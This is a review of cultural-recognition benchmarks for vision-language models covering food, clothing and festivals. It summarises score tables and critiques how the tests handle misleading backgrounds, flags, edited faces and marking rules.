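Food has the most evidence by far. Winata, Hudi and colleagues (2024) built *WORLDCUISINES*, which has more than a million questions in 30 languages and dialects about 2,414 dishes from Wikipedia. The larger of its two test sets has 60,000 questions, but only about 500 photographs for each type of question. In the multiple-choice questions, the model picks from five options, and the wrong ones are dishes with similar names and descriptions.

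The researchers asked for dish names in three ways. The plain version shows a picture and asks what the dish is. Another version adds a correct hint, for instance by asking what people in Brazil call the dish in a picture of *coxinha*. In the misleading version, the user mentions something irrelevant, such as lunch at a Korean restaurant the day before, and then asks about a plate of eggs Benedict. A separate set of questions asks where the dish comes from. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions, followed by that on open-ended questions.

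| Model | Name | Name, correct hint | Name, misleading remark | Place of origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.5 / 21.9 | 91.6 / 37.5 | 82.3 / 14.8 | 66.5 / 37.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 77.7 / 16.9 | 82.9 / 23.6 | 64.0 / 10.9 | 67.9 / 31.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.1 / 12.8 | 81.0 / 15.2 | 69.1 / 6.5 | 71.5 / 30.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 74.2 / 12.7 | 80.8 / 21.3 | 62.4 / 8.4 | 61.9 / 27.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.8 / 10.3 | 81.7 / 20.9 | 57.8 / 5.7 | 52.4 / 25.8 |

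All five models were better at naming a dish than at identifying its country in multiple-choice questions, but the reverse was true in open-ended questions. This is probably partly because a model answering freely has thousands of dish names to choose from but fewer than 200 countries. Marking also affects the results. Winata and colleagues accepted translations of a dish's name but otherwise relied on the names in Wikipedia, so an unusual spelling could count as wrong. Kim and colleagues, whose marker accepted other spellings, found that naming was more accurate than identifying the country for Azerbaijani dishes, even with open-ended questions. Any claim that models know dishes better than countries, or the reverse, should therefore be reported with the question format and the marking rule.

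The misleading remark lowered GPT-4o's multiple-choice accuracy by 6 points and GPT-4o mini's by 15. With about 500 photographs in each version, the margin of error on GPT-4o's drop could be as large as 4 points, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain. The remark gives no information about the dish, and a person would ignore it. Travellers who photograph their lunch may well mention yesterday's meal, so a test of how well a model serves them should include a few such remarks.

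Irawan and colleagues later ran GPT-5 on the multiple-choice questions. It scored 92.7% on names and 78.4% on places, a gap of 14 points compared with GPT-4o's 22. They give no open-ended score, which would show more clearly what GPT-5 can recall without a list of answers. The main WorldCuisines results also compare accuracy by the language of the question, not by the country of the dish, so readers can learn little from them about the accuracy gap between, for example, British and Burmese food.

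*CulturalMenuBench*, by Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026), tests newer models and includes regional cuisines within China. It covers 587 dishes, 200 from China and the rest from nine other countries, with photographs of the finished dish and of each cooking step. Models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, such as which ingredients match a picture, and yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture shows a particular dish. In a separate test, they were shown a Chinese dish or its cooking steps and picked its regional cuisine from four options. The table gives scores, in per cent, for the models that took all three tests.

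| Model | Multiple choice | Yes or no | Chinese regional cuisine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.6 | 78.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.2 | 72.5 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.1 | 72.2 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.7 | 76.1 | 43.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.4 | 64.4 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.2 | 68.9 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78.8 | 69.0 | 43.4 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

GPT-5.5, which did not take the regional test, had the best yes-or-no score at 81.4%. Five people averaged 86.9% on a sample of the questions. Models scored 10 to 24 points higher on multiple choice than on yes-or-no questions, and the gap ranged from 12 to 26 points across the ten languages. Correcting for lucky guesses widens the gap, because random guessing gets half the yes-or-no questions right. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 95% on multiple choice and 45% on yes-or-no questions.

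Zeng and colleagues conclude that models have the knowledge but can't apply it without options to compare. That may be partly true, but the two sets of questions also differ in content. Four of the ten yes-or-no tasks concern a dish's cuisine, while none of the 14 multiple-choice pairings listed in the paper's appendix do. The cuisine tasks can be much harder. GPT-5.1 scored 93.0% when judging whether a recipe matched a picture, but only 57.8% when judging whether two pictured dishes came from the same cuisine. Half the correct answers were "yes", but both the models and the human annotators leaned towards "no". A cleaner comparison would test the same facts in both formats.

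The regional test keeps the four-option format, so the format can't explain the fall from over 90% to about 50%. The researchers compare the best models' 56.1% with 69.0% for people, but the human figure is a majority vote among five people with expertise in different cuisines, who averaged 61.2% individually. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.3% when it was shown only the finished dish, which is close to that individual average. Many dishes are evidently hard for both people and models to place from photographs alone.

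Accuracy also varied within China. Across 11 model set-ups, it averaged 78.4% for Sichuan dishes, 29.5% for Shandong and 18.8% for Anhui, although the Anhui figure is based on only seven dishes. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Sichuan dishes are easier to recognise because their red chilli oil is easy to see. Sichuan food is also famous, so models may choose it when they are unsure. When the models were wrong, they chose a culturally related cuisine no more often than chance would predict. Many of the wrong answers may therefore be guesses, since a model with partial knowledge should confuse Cantonese food with Hakka food more often than with north-eastern food.

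When three models saw only the name of each dish, without any words that revealed the region, their accuracy rose by 7 to 18 points, to 67–70%. The models could therefore place many dishes by name but failed to identify them from pictures. Lavrouk and colleagues found much the same for post-Soviet dishes. For models with this pattern, adding labelled photographs would help more than adding text about regional cooking.

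All the photographs, including those of Thai, Italian and Mexican food, came from MeishiChina, a Chinese recipe site. They show how contributors to a Chinese site cook foreign dishes, so the country scores don't measure how well models recognise a meal cooked in Bangkok. Because of the site's categories, "Mexican bread", a Chinese bakery product, counted as Mexican cuisine until the researchers removed it. As a check, they collected 50 dishes from an Italian recipe site. Four models recognised 92% to 98% of them but picked the right Italian region for only 56% to 80%. The sample is small, but models can evidently score highly for Italy while confusing its regions, as they can for China.

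### Clothing: few pictures and old models

A viewer can identify a garment by its cut, weave, pattern or how it is worn. Cut is usually the easiest to see. A Korean woman's *hanbok* has a short jacket over a full, high-waisted skirt, while a Japanese kimono is a straight robe with a wide sash. Weave is harder to see. Weavers make Ghanaian kente in narrow strips and sew them together, but a printed copy looks much the same from a few metres away. A pattern can identify a single region until factories elsewhere copy it. A sari is one long piece of cloth that women in Gujarat and Maharashtra traditionally drape differently, so its region may be harder to identify when it is folded on a shop counter than when someone is wearing it.

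Full-length photographs of people tend to show the cut of a garment but not the weave of its cloth, and an encoder that shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels loses even more detail. A tester can check whether the missing detail affects the model's answer by adding a close-up of the cloth and asking the question again.

Models can also describe clothing correctly without identifying it. For *Zero-Shot Captioning for Cultural Heritage*, Yotolembah, Yudistira and Setyawan (2026) collected 3,800 photographs of Indonesian dress, 100 for each of 38 provinces, with captions by anthropologists and textile scholars. One photograph shows a wedding couple from Aceh. The expert caption names the groom's *Linto Baro* outfit and *Meukutop* headdress, and the bride's *kebaya* and songket. GIT, a general captioning model, wrote "A man and a woman in traditional dress." InstructBLIP, another general model,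 described elaborate red and gold ceremonial costumes.

BLIP was more specific about a couple from East Java, writing that they were in traditional Javanese wedding costume, which names the right island but not the province. Five people with relevant knowledge rated the cultural accuracy of captions for 80 photographs, giving BLIP an average of 3.1 out of 5 and InstructBLIP 3.6.

These results are poor evidence of how the models people use in late 2026 perform, because CLIP, BLIP, InstructBLIP and GIT are several years old and much weaker. Captions can also leave out details that a model could supply. "Traditional dress" is a true description, and a model that writes it might still name the garment if asked. Before concluding that a model can't identify a garment, a tester should ask it directly what the garment is called and where people wear it.

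The province labels also need checking. The published list includes "South Central Java" and "North East Kalimantan", which are not Indonesian provinces, and omits two real ones, West Sumatra and the Bangka Belitung Islands. Yotolembah and colleagues also trained a captioning model without any pictures or captions from Aceh, and it still named the *Linto Baro* and the *Meukutop*. It almost certainly learned those Acehnese words from other provinces' captions, so it may not do as well on a province whose vocabulary is entirely new to it.

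The cultural part of *MiSCHiEF*, by Banerjee, Madi and colleagues (2026), has 279 pairs of generated pictures with almost identical captions, such as "A person wearing a Kente cloth" and the same sentence with "Poncho". For each pair, the researchers made one picture, edited it to fit the other caption while keeping the rest of the scene, and checked the results by hand. Because the scenes match, a model is much less likely to get the answer from the background.

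GPT-4o chose the right one of two pictures for a given caption 93.2% of the time, and the right one of two captions for a given picture 86.2% of the time. But when it had to match both captions to both pictures, it got only 57.5% right. It seems to have struggled with the more complicated task. Lack of knowledge can't explain the drop, because a model that picks the right picture for 93% of captions should be able to get both captions right in at least 86% of pairs. The researchers give 25% as the score for random guessing on the matching task. But if each caption must go with a different picture, there are only two possible answers, so guessing scores 50% and several of the models did no better than chance.

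LLaVA-NeXT-Video, one of the smaller models, answered "yes" to every caption, so it accepted the wrong captions along with the correct ones. It would get a perfect score on a test that used only pictures of kimonos and the question "Is this a kimono?"

MiSCHiEF is a less demanding test of clothing recognition than its near-identical pairs suggest, because the scene stays the same but the garments can look very different, such as a kente cloth and a poncho. Telling Indonesian batik from Malaysian batik, or one Indonesian province's songket from another's, is much harder. Banerjee and colleagues don't report clothing separately from food, holidays, architecture and the other subjects, so it is unclear whether clothing was harder. They tested GPT-4o and four small open models, none of them recent.

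There is little other evidence on clothing. It is the smallest category in CulturalVQA, and Irawan and colleagues included fewer garments than countries. MixCuBe, by Kim and colleagues, is the only test here built on exactly food, clothing and festivals, but it covers five countries. These tests show that models sometimes fail badly on clothing, as InternVL did on Azerbaijani dress, but they are too limited to rank countries or to establish whether the gap for clothing is larger than the gap for food.

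### Festivals: the hardest to label

A photograph can show a whole dish or garment, but only one moment of a festival. A picture of Diwali might show oil lamps, sweets, fireworks or a family in new clothes. None of these is unique to Diwali, and many festival photographs show little more than a crowd.

Neighbouring countries also share festival dates and customs. In mid-April, people in Myanmar, Thailand, Laos and Cambodia celebrate the new year by throwing water. The festival is called *Thingyan* in Myanmar and *Songkran* in Thailand, but a photograph of two soaked teenagers with buckets could come from any of the four countries. Iranians, Azerbaijanis and many Central Asians celebrate Nowruz in March. As with plov, a test that accepts only one country for such pictures penalises the others that share the festival.

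Irawan and colleagues avoided these difficulties by leaving festivals out, and the tests that do include them disagree about how well models recognise them.

*GIMMICK* (Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test, covering 728 traditions from 144 countries, drawn from UNESCO's lists of intangible heritage. GPT-4o used UNESCO's descriptions to draft 9,900 questions about the pictures, and 18 trained annotators from different cultural backgrounds helped reduce these to 2,233. The five commercial models averaged 30% on questions about food, 10% on festivals and 8% on rituals. In CulturalVQA, by contrast, GPT-4o scored above 80% on celebrations, which were among its best subjects.

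The choice of festivals probably explains much of the disagreement. One CulturalVQA question asks which holiday season some items belong to, and the answer is Christmas. UNESCO's lists include many local traditions little known to outsiders, and the answers are often rare local words. GIMMICK also counted an answer only if it began with the expected words, so "a drum" would be wrong if the expected answer was "drum". When Schneider and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the answers instead, the scores rose but the regional pattern stayed the same. The answers to food questions may also have been more everyday words, which would be easier to match. The difference between 30% and 10% is large enough that some of it is probably real, but it reflects how obscure the festivals are and how people write their names as well as what the models know.

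On the most complex tasks in GIMMICK, models scored up to 14.7 points higher on Western Europe and North America than on sub-Saharan Africa. GPT-4o, the best model, averaged only 25.4% on the picture questions overall and 31.6% on those about the West. But when models chose a tradition's country from a short list, most of the larger ones scored around 90%, and scores hardly differed between regions. These high scores were due in large part to the titles, which the models usually saw along with the pictures. A title such as *Yuki-tsumugi*, a Japanese way of making silk, reveals the country to anyone who recognises the language, and models did poorly when they saw only the pictures. GIMMICK has about 15 picture questions per country, so Schneider and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about single countries.

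*From Local Concepts to Universals*, by Bhatia, Ravi and colleagues (2024), tests image search instead of question answering. Its collection, part of a benchmark called GlobalRG, has 3,000 pictures: three for each of 20 subjects in 50 countries. The subjects include "festival", "clothing" and "marriage". A model receives one of these words and ranks the pictures by how well they match it. The researchers then measure how evenly the top pictures are spread across countries,

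diversity = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *m*,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the top pictures that come from country *i* and *m* is the number of countries among them. The result is close to 0 if nearly all the pictures come from one country, and 1 if they are spread evenly.

The seven models scored between 0.91 and 0.95 on this measure for their top ten pictures. These scores are high, but *m* counts only the countries that appear, so five British pictures and five American ones would score a perfect 1. The measure also doesn't account for what the pictures show. BLIP-2's top wedding pictures came largely from the Middle East, yet the brides wore white dresses. Funeral pictures were overwhelmingly European, and breakfast pictures usually showed eggs, sausages and toast.

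Many brides in Beirut and Istanbul marry in white, so these pictures may be accurate, but the search results leave out other customs, such as a henna night or a red wedding sari. Bhatia and colleagues base this point on the top five pictures for a few subjects, and they don't count how many of the available pictures showed white dresses. A fairer test would have people from each country mark which pictures show a local custom, then compare those pictures' share of the search results with their share of the whole collection. The models date from 2024 or earlier and can only match pictures with text, so the findings apply more to image search than to chat assistants.

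Fire scenes are particularly risky because a bonfire festival and a burning building can both fill a photograph with flames, smoke and a crowd in the dark. *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (2025), a study of fire-themed scenes, found that models sometimes mistook emergencies for celebrations. A test made up only of festival pictures can't reveal this mistake, because "festival" is always a correct description. Testers should also include accidents, protests and ordinary crowds from the same countries, and count how often the model calls them celebrations.

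## Testing whether the model looks at the item or its surroundings

A model that answers "South Korea" for a photograph of kimchi may have recognised the kimchi, or it may have relied on the Korean family around the table. Ordinary test photographs can't show which it did, because the food, the people and the room usually suggest the same country. *Culture In a Frame* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that such single-culture photographs also make tests relatively easy.

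Researchers edit photographs to test whether a model relies on the item or its surroundings. They keep the item, change one other element and count how many of the model's answers change. The new element is a conflicting cue if it suggests a different country from the item. For example, a Brazilian flag is a conflicting cue when placed beside a Filipino dish.

### Changing one thing at a time

A changed answer can have several causes, so each step needs a check.

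1. Choose photographs in which the item alone is enough to identify the country. To check, crop each picture to the item and ask people who know the cuisine or clothing where it comes from.
2. Make an edited picture with one conflicting cue. Then make a control copy with the same software and the same amount of repainting, but with an element that fits, such as a different Korean woman eating the kimchi. If accuracy falls just as much on the control copy, the cause is the editing and not the cue.
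3. Show both copies to people who know the item, and drop any picture in which the item itself has changed. Software that repaints a face can also smooth away the embroidery on a collar.
4. Ask the same question about every version, and ask about the original twice. Models often choose their words partly at random, so some answers change without any edit.
5. Record which country each answer names as well as whether it is right.

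The last step matters because accuracy alone can hide most of the changes in the model's answers. If a model gets 80 of 100 originals right and 70 of the edited pictures, it may have lost ten correct answers and gained none, or lost 25 and gained 15. If it also names the cue's country for 18 of the edited pictures and four of the control copies, the cue accounts for about 14 answers in a hundred.

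### Replacing the person

Kim and colleagues changed the people shown in the photographs in their test, MixCuBe. They started with 33 photographs for each kind of item in each of five countries, 495 in all. Software found up to three faces in each picture and marked the area to repaint. An image generator then filled that area with people who looked African, white ("Caucasian" in the paper), East Asian or South Asian. With four edited copies of every original, the test has 2,475 pictures.

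The table shows how often each model named the right country, in per cent. The first number in each cell is for the originals and the second is the average for the four edited sets.

| Pictures | GPT-4o | GLM-4v-Plus | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan, clothing | 79 → 27 | 47 → 20 | 65 → 55 |
| Azerbaijan, food | 33 → 3 | 0 → 1 | 42 → 24 |
| Azerbaijan, festivals | 15 → 4 | 15 → 3 | 30 → 27 |
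| Myanmar, clothing | 82 → 64 | 58 → 41 | 91 → 70 |
| Myanmar, food | 76 → 60 | 15 → 7 | 76 → 70 |
| Myanmar, festivals | 33 → 36 | 9 → 7 | 55 → 54 |
| South Korea, clothing | 100 → 98 | 94 → 86 | 100 → 95 |
| South Korea, food | 100 → 99 | 88 → 80 | 100 → 92 |
| South Korea, festivals | 100 → 98 | 94 → 84 | 100 → 91 |
| UK, clothing | 91 → 92 | 91 → 89 | 94 → 88 |
| UK, food | 88 → 87 | 79 → 80 | 91 → 86 |
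| UK, festivals | 88 → 85 | 76 → 70 | 88 → 72 |
| US, clothing | 76 → 72 | 91 → 87 | 91 → 90 |
| US, food | 70 → 72 | 91 → 92 | 82 → 87 |
| US, festivals | 70 → 70 | 94 → 89 | 76 → 70 |

On the original images, the average score across all three models and all three kinds of item was 97% for South Korea, 87% for the UK, 82% for the US, 55% for Myanmar and 36% for Azerbaijan. The statement that InternVL scored below 20% on Azerbaijani food, Azerbaijani clothing and Myanmar's food is inconsistent with its detailed scores, which were 42%, 65% and 76% respectively. GLM-4v-Plus was the model with the very low food scores.

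The order of countries isn't the same for every model. GPT-4o did slightly better on food and clothing from Myanmar than on American food and clothing. American items may be harder to link to one country because many are common all over the world, although the researchers left out obvious cases such as pizza.

Replacing the people lowered accuracy by 7.64 percentage points on average. The drop was 18 points for Azerbaijan, 10 for Myanmar, 6 for South Korea, 4 for the UK and 1 for the US. The average accuracy gap between the UK and Azerbaijan therefore grew from 51 points on the original pictures to 65 on the edited ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that models are more accurate for high-resource cultures and less sensitive to such changes.

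A small drop doesn't always mean that a model ignores the people. GLM-4v-Plus got none of the original Azerbaijani food pictures right, so its score couldn't fall. GPT-4o lost only 11 points on Azerbaijani festivals, but it had started at 15%.

InternVL is a partial exception to the pattern. When the new people looked South Asian, its score fell by 27 points on Korean food, 24 on Korean festivals and 30 on British festivals. Across all its results, the score fell by 14 points with South Asian faces and by between 3 and 6 with the other three groups. A model that scores well on a country's ordinary photographs may therefore still fail to recognise a British street party when the people in the picture look South Asian.

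### How much 33 pictures can show

The largest drop in the test was in GPT-4o's accuracy on Azerbaijani clothing with South Asian faces, which fell from 79% to 21%. Kim and colleagues report this in their abstract as a difference of up to 58%. There were 33 pictures, so the number of correct answers fell from about 26 to 7. The margin of error for the drop is between 17 and 28 points, depending on how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. The drop is certainly real, but its size is uncertain. It is also the largest of 180 comparisons, and the largest of many results tends to overstate the true effect.

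Most of the other comparisons use too few pictures to interpret individually. Each picture accounts for 3 percentage points, so at least six answers must change, or 18 points, for a standard sign test to put the probability of such a lopsided result below 5%, even if all the changes are in the same direction. GPT-4o's rise from 33% to 48% on Myanmar's festivals with East Asian faces is smaller than that and could easily be luck.

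Of the 180 comparisons, 28 show a net loss of six pictures or more, and 24 of those are for Azerbaijan or Myanmar. The evidence that models are more easily misled on these two countries is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a claim about any single combination of model, kind of item and face.

### Was it really the face?

Damage from the editing could also explain the drops. When the first attempt failed, the researchers wrote a new instruction for the image generator. One of these instructions was "An East Asian couple in Myanmar traditional clothes", which may cause the generator to redraw the clothes that the model is supposed to recognise. Automatic checks removed pictures that were of poor quality or had changed too much. They also removed pictures that had changed too little, and leaving these out probably makes the average drop larger.

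The models may also have seen the original pictures in training. If so, editing a picture might stop a model from connecting it with its caption, whatever the new person looks like.

Under both explanations, any new face should lower accuracy by about the same amount, so the best check is to replace people with others who resemble the local population. When Kim and colleagues did this, accuracy fell by only 2.04 points. This figure appears to leave out Azerbaijan and the US, because the published scores give exactly this average for East Asian faces in the Korean and Burmese pictures and white faces in the British ones. In the same three countries, accuracy fell by 7.8 points when the new faces did not match the local population. The difference is good evidence that apparent ethnicity matters, because the same software made all the edits.

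The evidence for Azerbaijan is weaker, although its drops in accuracy are the largest. GPT-4o's accuracy on clothing fell from 79% to 29% with African, white and East Asian faces, and to 21% with South Asian ones. None of the four groups obviously matches people in Azerbaijan, so the test has no control copy for that country. The model may have treated all four faces as foreign, but the numbers would be much the same if the editing had damaged the images or stopped the model from matching them to pictures it had already seen.

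Other results make it unlikely that the edits severely damaged the items in the pictures. InternVL's score on the same edited clothing pictures fell only from 65% to 55%, so most of the garments whose country it had identified were still recognisable. Most of the Azerbaijani dishes were also still recognisable, since GPT-4o named 70% of them after the edits, compared with 85% before. Yet it identified the country for only 3%, and assigned the dishes to other countries instead.

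The remaining possible explanation is that the models had already seen the original photographs. To rule this out, a tester could make two edited sets from new photographs of Azerbaijani dress, one with Azerbaijani faces and the other with foreign ones. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the test needs repeating anyway to show how a current model behaves.

### Changing the background

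*World in a Frame* changes what surrounds a dish. Its test, CultureMix, starts with 247 dishes from 30 countries. The researchers cut each dish out of its photograph and put it on a plain white background. They then added a second dish, a street or landmark from one of five continents, or both. Each dish appears in front of 50 backgrounds. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

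| Picture | Country | Name of the dish |
|---|---|---|
| Dish alone | 26.1 | 17.0 |
| With a second dish | 25.2 | 15.7 |
| With a background | 12.2 | 8.7 |
| With both | 14.6 | 9.8 |

Adding a second dish to the image lowered accuracy in identifying the country by about one point, while adding a background lowered it by 14 points. With a background, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 48.7% to 25.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 45.7% to 28.6%.

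These scores are low even for a dish shown alone, partly because some of the country labels are odd. The published list puts Japanese karaage (fried chicken) under Kenya, Georgian khachapuri (cheese bread) under Sudan, and Nigerian edikang ikong (a soup) under Germany. The labels may reflect what contributors cook and eat, but a model that answers "Georgia" for khachapuri hasn't failed to recognise it. The odd labels affect the comparison between backgrounds less, because each dish keeps the same label on every background.

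Two of the ten models also have suspicious results. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly named 6.7% of the dishes in front of streets but none in front of landmarks, and its larger version did almost as badly. They may have named the landmark instead of the dish, or the processing may have gone wrong. Leaving both out reduces the average drop only from 13.9 points to 12.9.

### Is it the culture or the clutter?

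A background can also make a dish harder to see. To make the background pictures, the image generator had to change the view of the plate from top-down to that of someone sitting at the table, and add the table and shadows. Accuracy fell by about half for both the dish's name and its country, as one would expect if the food had become harder to recognise.

The control would show the same dish at the same angle in a setting with no national character, such as a plain kitchen. *World in a Frame* has no such pictures, but the researchers did test neutral objects by placing an apple, a car, a pair of scissors or a teddy bear in the picture with the dish. They used entropy to measure how much a model's answers varied. Entropy is zero if the model names the same country for every version of a dish, and it grows as the answers spread over more countries.

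The average entropy of the models' answers, which measures their inconsistency, was 0.20 for a dish alone, 0.58 with a neutral object and 0.65 with a second dish. Most of the inconsistency that a second dish causes would therefore also arise with a neutral object such as a teddy bear. Four of the ten models, including GPT-5, were more inconsistent with neutral objects than with a second dish. The researchers conclude that cultural signals drive the changes in the answers, but for a second dish these averages support only a small cultural effect. The averages include pairs of dishes from the same country, which tend to help the model, so they understate the effect of adding a foreign dish.

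Entropy rose to 2.19 with a background, but that figure isn't comparable with the others. Each dish has 50 pictures with backgrounds and only about four with a second dish. Four pictures can produce at most four different answers, so their entropy can't rise nearly as high as it can with 50.

The best evidence that backgrounds mislead models is which countries the models switched to. Across all the kinds of mixed picture, 15% of answers moved to the country of the added dish or background, and another 12% moved to a different country on the same continent. Accuracy was also highest when the background came from the dish's own country and lowest when it came from another continent. Clutter and a new camera angle would lower accuracy in every setting, but they wouldn't make a model choose the country in the background. The 14-point drop probably comes from both effects, but nobody can say how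 much each contributes without a plain kitchen for comparison.

If a model gave inconsistent answers for a dish on a white background, its answers also usually changed more when something else was in the picture. Much of the greater sensitivity for countries such as Azerbaijan may therefore arise because models have learned less about their food and clothing.

### One hundred real photographs

To test whether its results hold outside generated pictures, *World in a Frame* uses 100 photographs of tables with more than one dish. Half show dishes from one country and half show dishes from different countries. A red box marks the dish in question, and 219 single dishes cropped from the photographs serve as a comparison. Average accuracy in identifying the dish's country was 69.4% for the crops, 76.3% when the other food came from the same country and 60.9% when it came from elsewhere.

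| Model | Cropped dish | Same-country table | Mixed table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8 | 92.2 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 75.0 |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 74.9 | 89.6 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.1 | 74.8 | 37.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 56.6 | 67.8 | 66.3 |

The scores are consistent with samples of 115 dishes on same-country tables and 104 on mixed ones. At these sample sizes, the 15-point difference for GPT-5 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 7-point difference for Gemini could be. Dishes in the same photograph aren't independent, so the real margins of error are wider than the usual formula gives.

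The two halves also show different food, and the dishes on mixed tables may be harder to recognise. Comparing each dish in its full photograph with the crop of the same dish would be fairer, but the published scores combine the crops from both halves. All 100 photographs test the effect of other dishes, so the evidence for the much larger effect of backgrounds still comes from generated pictures.

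### A flag in the corner

Irawan and colleagues used more explicit cues in their test, ConfusedTourist, which has 243 dishes, garments and instruments from 57 countries, although the published list names only 53. They pasted another country's flag into the top right corner of a picture, a photograph of a landmark into the bottom left, or both. Each was at most a fifth of the picture's width and height, so each covered at most 4% of it. The other country was either near the item's own or far away. In another version, they based the pairs on how similar the items' descriptions were.

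The paper's summary reports drops of up to 18.4 points for a pasted flag and 6.9 for a landmark, but individual results were often much worse. The table shows country accuracy, in per cent, for some of the 14 model settings.

| Model | No cue | Distant landmark | Nearby landmark | Distant flag | Nearby flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 64.5 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 65.4 | 55.0 | 63.5 | 34.1 |
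| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 55.0 | 31.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.8 | 52.6 | 52.1 | 37.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.3 | 52.6 | 47.4 | 34.6 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9 | 41.7 | 38.4 | 10.4 | 8.1 |

Across all 14 settings, a distant country's flag lowered accuracy by 13 points and a nearby country's flag by 25. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost little accuracy with distant flags but 31 points with nearby ones. This makes sense if the model considers both the item and the flag, since a Malaysian flag is more believable than a Norwegian one in a picture of Indonesian cloth.

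The researchers also counted how many wrong answers named the flag's country. For GPT-5, 33% of errors did so when the flag was from a distant country and 76% when it was from a neighbouring one. A neighbouring country is a common wrong answer even without a flag, so a tester should count how often the model names that neighbour for the unedited picture and subtract this baseline from the second figure.

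With distant flags, this problem is small. About 21% of Gemini's answers named the distant country, yet its accuracy fell by only 2 points. Most of those answers would apparently have been wrong anyway, so the flag mainly affected the answer when the model had no good one. Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, named the flag's country for about 85% of the pictures whether the country was near or far, so it was in effect relying on the flag and ignoring the dish.

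More reasoning seems to have made GPT-5 less easily misled by pasted flags. Nearby flags lowered its score by 28 points on the minimal reasoning setting and by 17 on the high one. The paper reports no significant benefit from reasoning, but its detailed results don't support that conclusion, at least for GPT-5.

A pasted flag is also an unusual cue because menus and recipe sites use small flags to label dishes, so a model may treat the flag as a label. Researchers can check this by pasting in something equally conspicuous but unrelated to any country, such as a football club's badge. If accuracy falls with the flag but not with the badge, the flag's meaning is the cause of the drop.

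### Generated scenes and attention maps

Irawan and colleagues also used an image generator to place each item in a natural-looking scene with the other country's flag or landmark. These scenes lowered accuracy by 17.34 points on average, compared with 8.43 points for pasted cues. The researchers take this as a sign that realistic scenes mislead models more.

Some of the extra drop probably comes from changes the image generator made to the item. With a distant landmark in a generated scene, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 13.6 points, but only about 8% of its answers named the landmark's country. At least 6 points of the drop therefore came from answers that named a third country, which the landmark doesn't explain. The researchers rated a sample of 130 generated pictures at 4.49 out of 5, but their scale measured how natural the edit looked, not whether a cook would still recognise the dish. Clothing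 scored lowest, and its pictures had been through the generator twice, because the researchers first used the generator to separate each garment from the person wearing it. Scenes from the item's own country, generated in the same way, would have shown how much the generator alone lowers accuracy.

To see why the errors happen, the researchers mapped the *attention* of Qwen3-VL-30B, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the model's calculation. In their examples, the weights were high on the flag and low on the dish. Certain words in the question, including geographical ones, seemed to direct attention to the flag. When the researchers removed such words and told the model to judge by the item itself, attention often moved back to the item and some answers improved, but in one clothing example the new wording turned a right answer into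 a wrong one.

These maps are weak evidence about the cause. They come from a few examples and one model, chosen because its errors so often followed the flag. A model can also give a flag a lot of weight without basing its answer on it. Changing the flag and checking whether the answer changes is a more direct test, which the main experiment had already done. The new wording both removed some words and added an instruction, so either change could have caused the improvement.

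Gemini's written reasoning suggests the same explanation but has similar limits. In one example, the model described an embroidered blouse, recognised Romania's flag and parliament building, and concluded "Definitely Romania." In some other cases, it dismissed landmarks as unrelated to the object.

### When the place is the right answer

In the tests described so far, a model should rely on the item and ignore its setting. Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) reversed this in *GeoBiaset* by asking where a photograph was taken. They chose 329 photographs with known coordinates, 47 from each of seven parts of the world, and used an image generator to add a person to the foreground. They made 28 edited copies of each photograph, varying the person's apparent race (seven groups), gender (man or woman) and clothing (unspecified or typical of the group).

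Adding a person doesn't change the right answer, because a woman in a kimono can stand on a street in Lisbon, but it made every model less accurate. The table gives the percentage of answers within 2,500 kilometres of the right place.

| Model | Original | With a person added |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| GeoCLIP | 81.9 | 55.3 |
| G3 | 81.6 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3 | 65.3 |
| Img2Loc | 70.3 | 37.5 |
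| DeepSeek-VL | 64.7 | 51.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 58.0 | 43.2 |

GeoCLIP, G3 and Img2Loc, which are specialised for locating photographs, lost much more than the general vision-language models. Larger general models still lost between 13 and 16 points.

To find out whether the answers moved towards the added person's supposed home, the researchers assigned each racial group a list of countries. Their main measure, POPI-A, starts with the photographs that a model originally placed outside that region and gives the share that it places inside the region once the person is there:

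POPI-A = (outside before and inside after) / (outside before).

If a model places 200 photographs outside East Asia, but places 40 of them in East Asia when an East Asian man appears, its POPI-A is 20%. POPI-A was between 16% and 24% for the general models in the table and above 28% for the specialised ones.

POPI-A doesn't subtract the moves that would have happened with anybody in the picture. If 15 of those 200 photographs also move to East Asia when the man looks Latin American, the effect of his apparent race is closer to 12.5% than to 20%. The regions are also crude. The list for "Black" covers nearly all of Africa, including Egypt and Morocco, and the one for "White" includes both Canada and New Zealand. Comparisons between groups, such as GeoCLIP's 37.1% for Black people and 16.5% for white people, therefore depend partly on how the researchers defined the regions.

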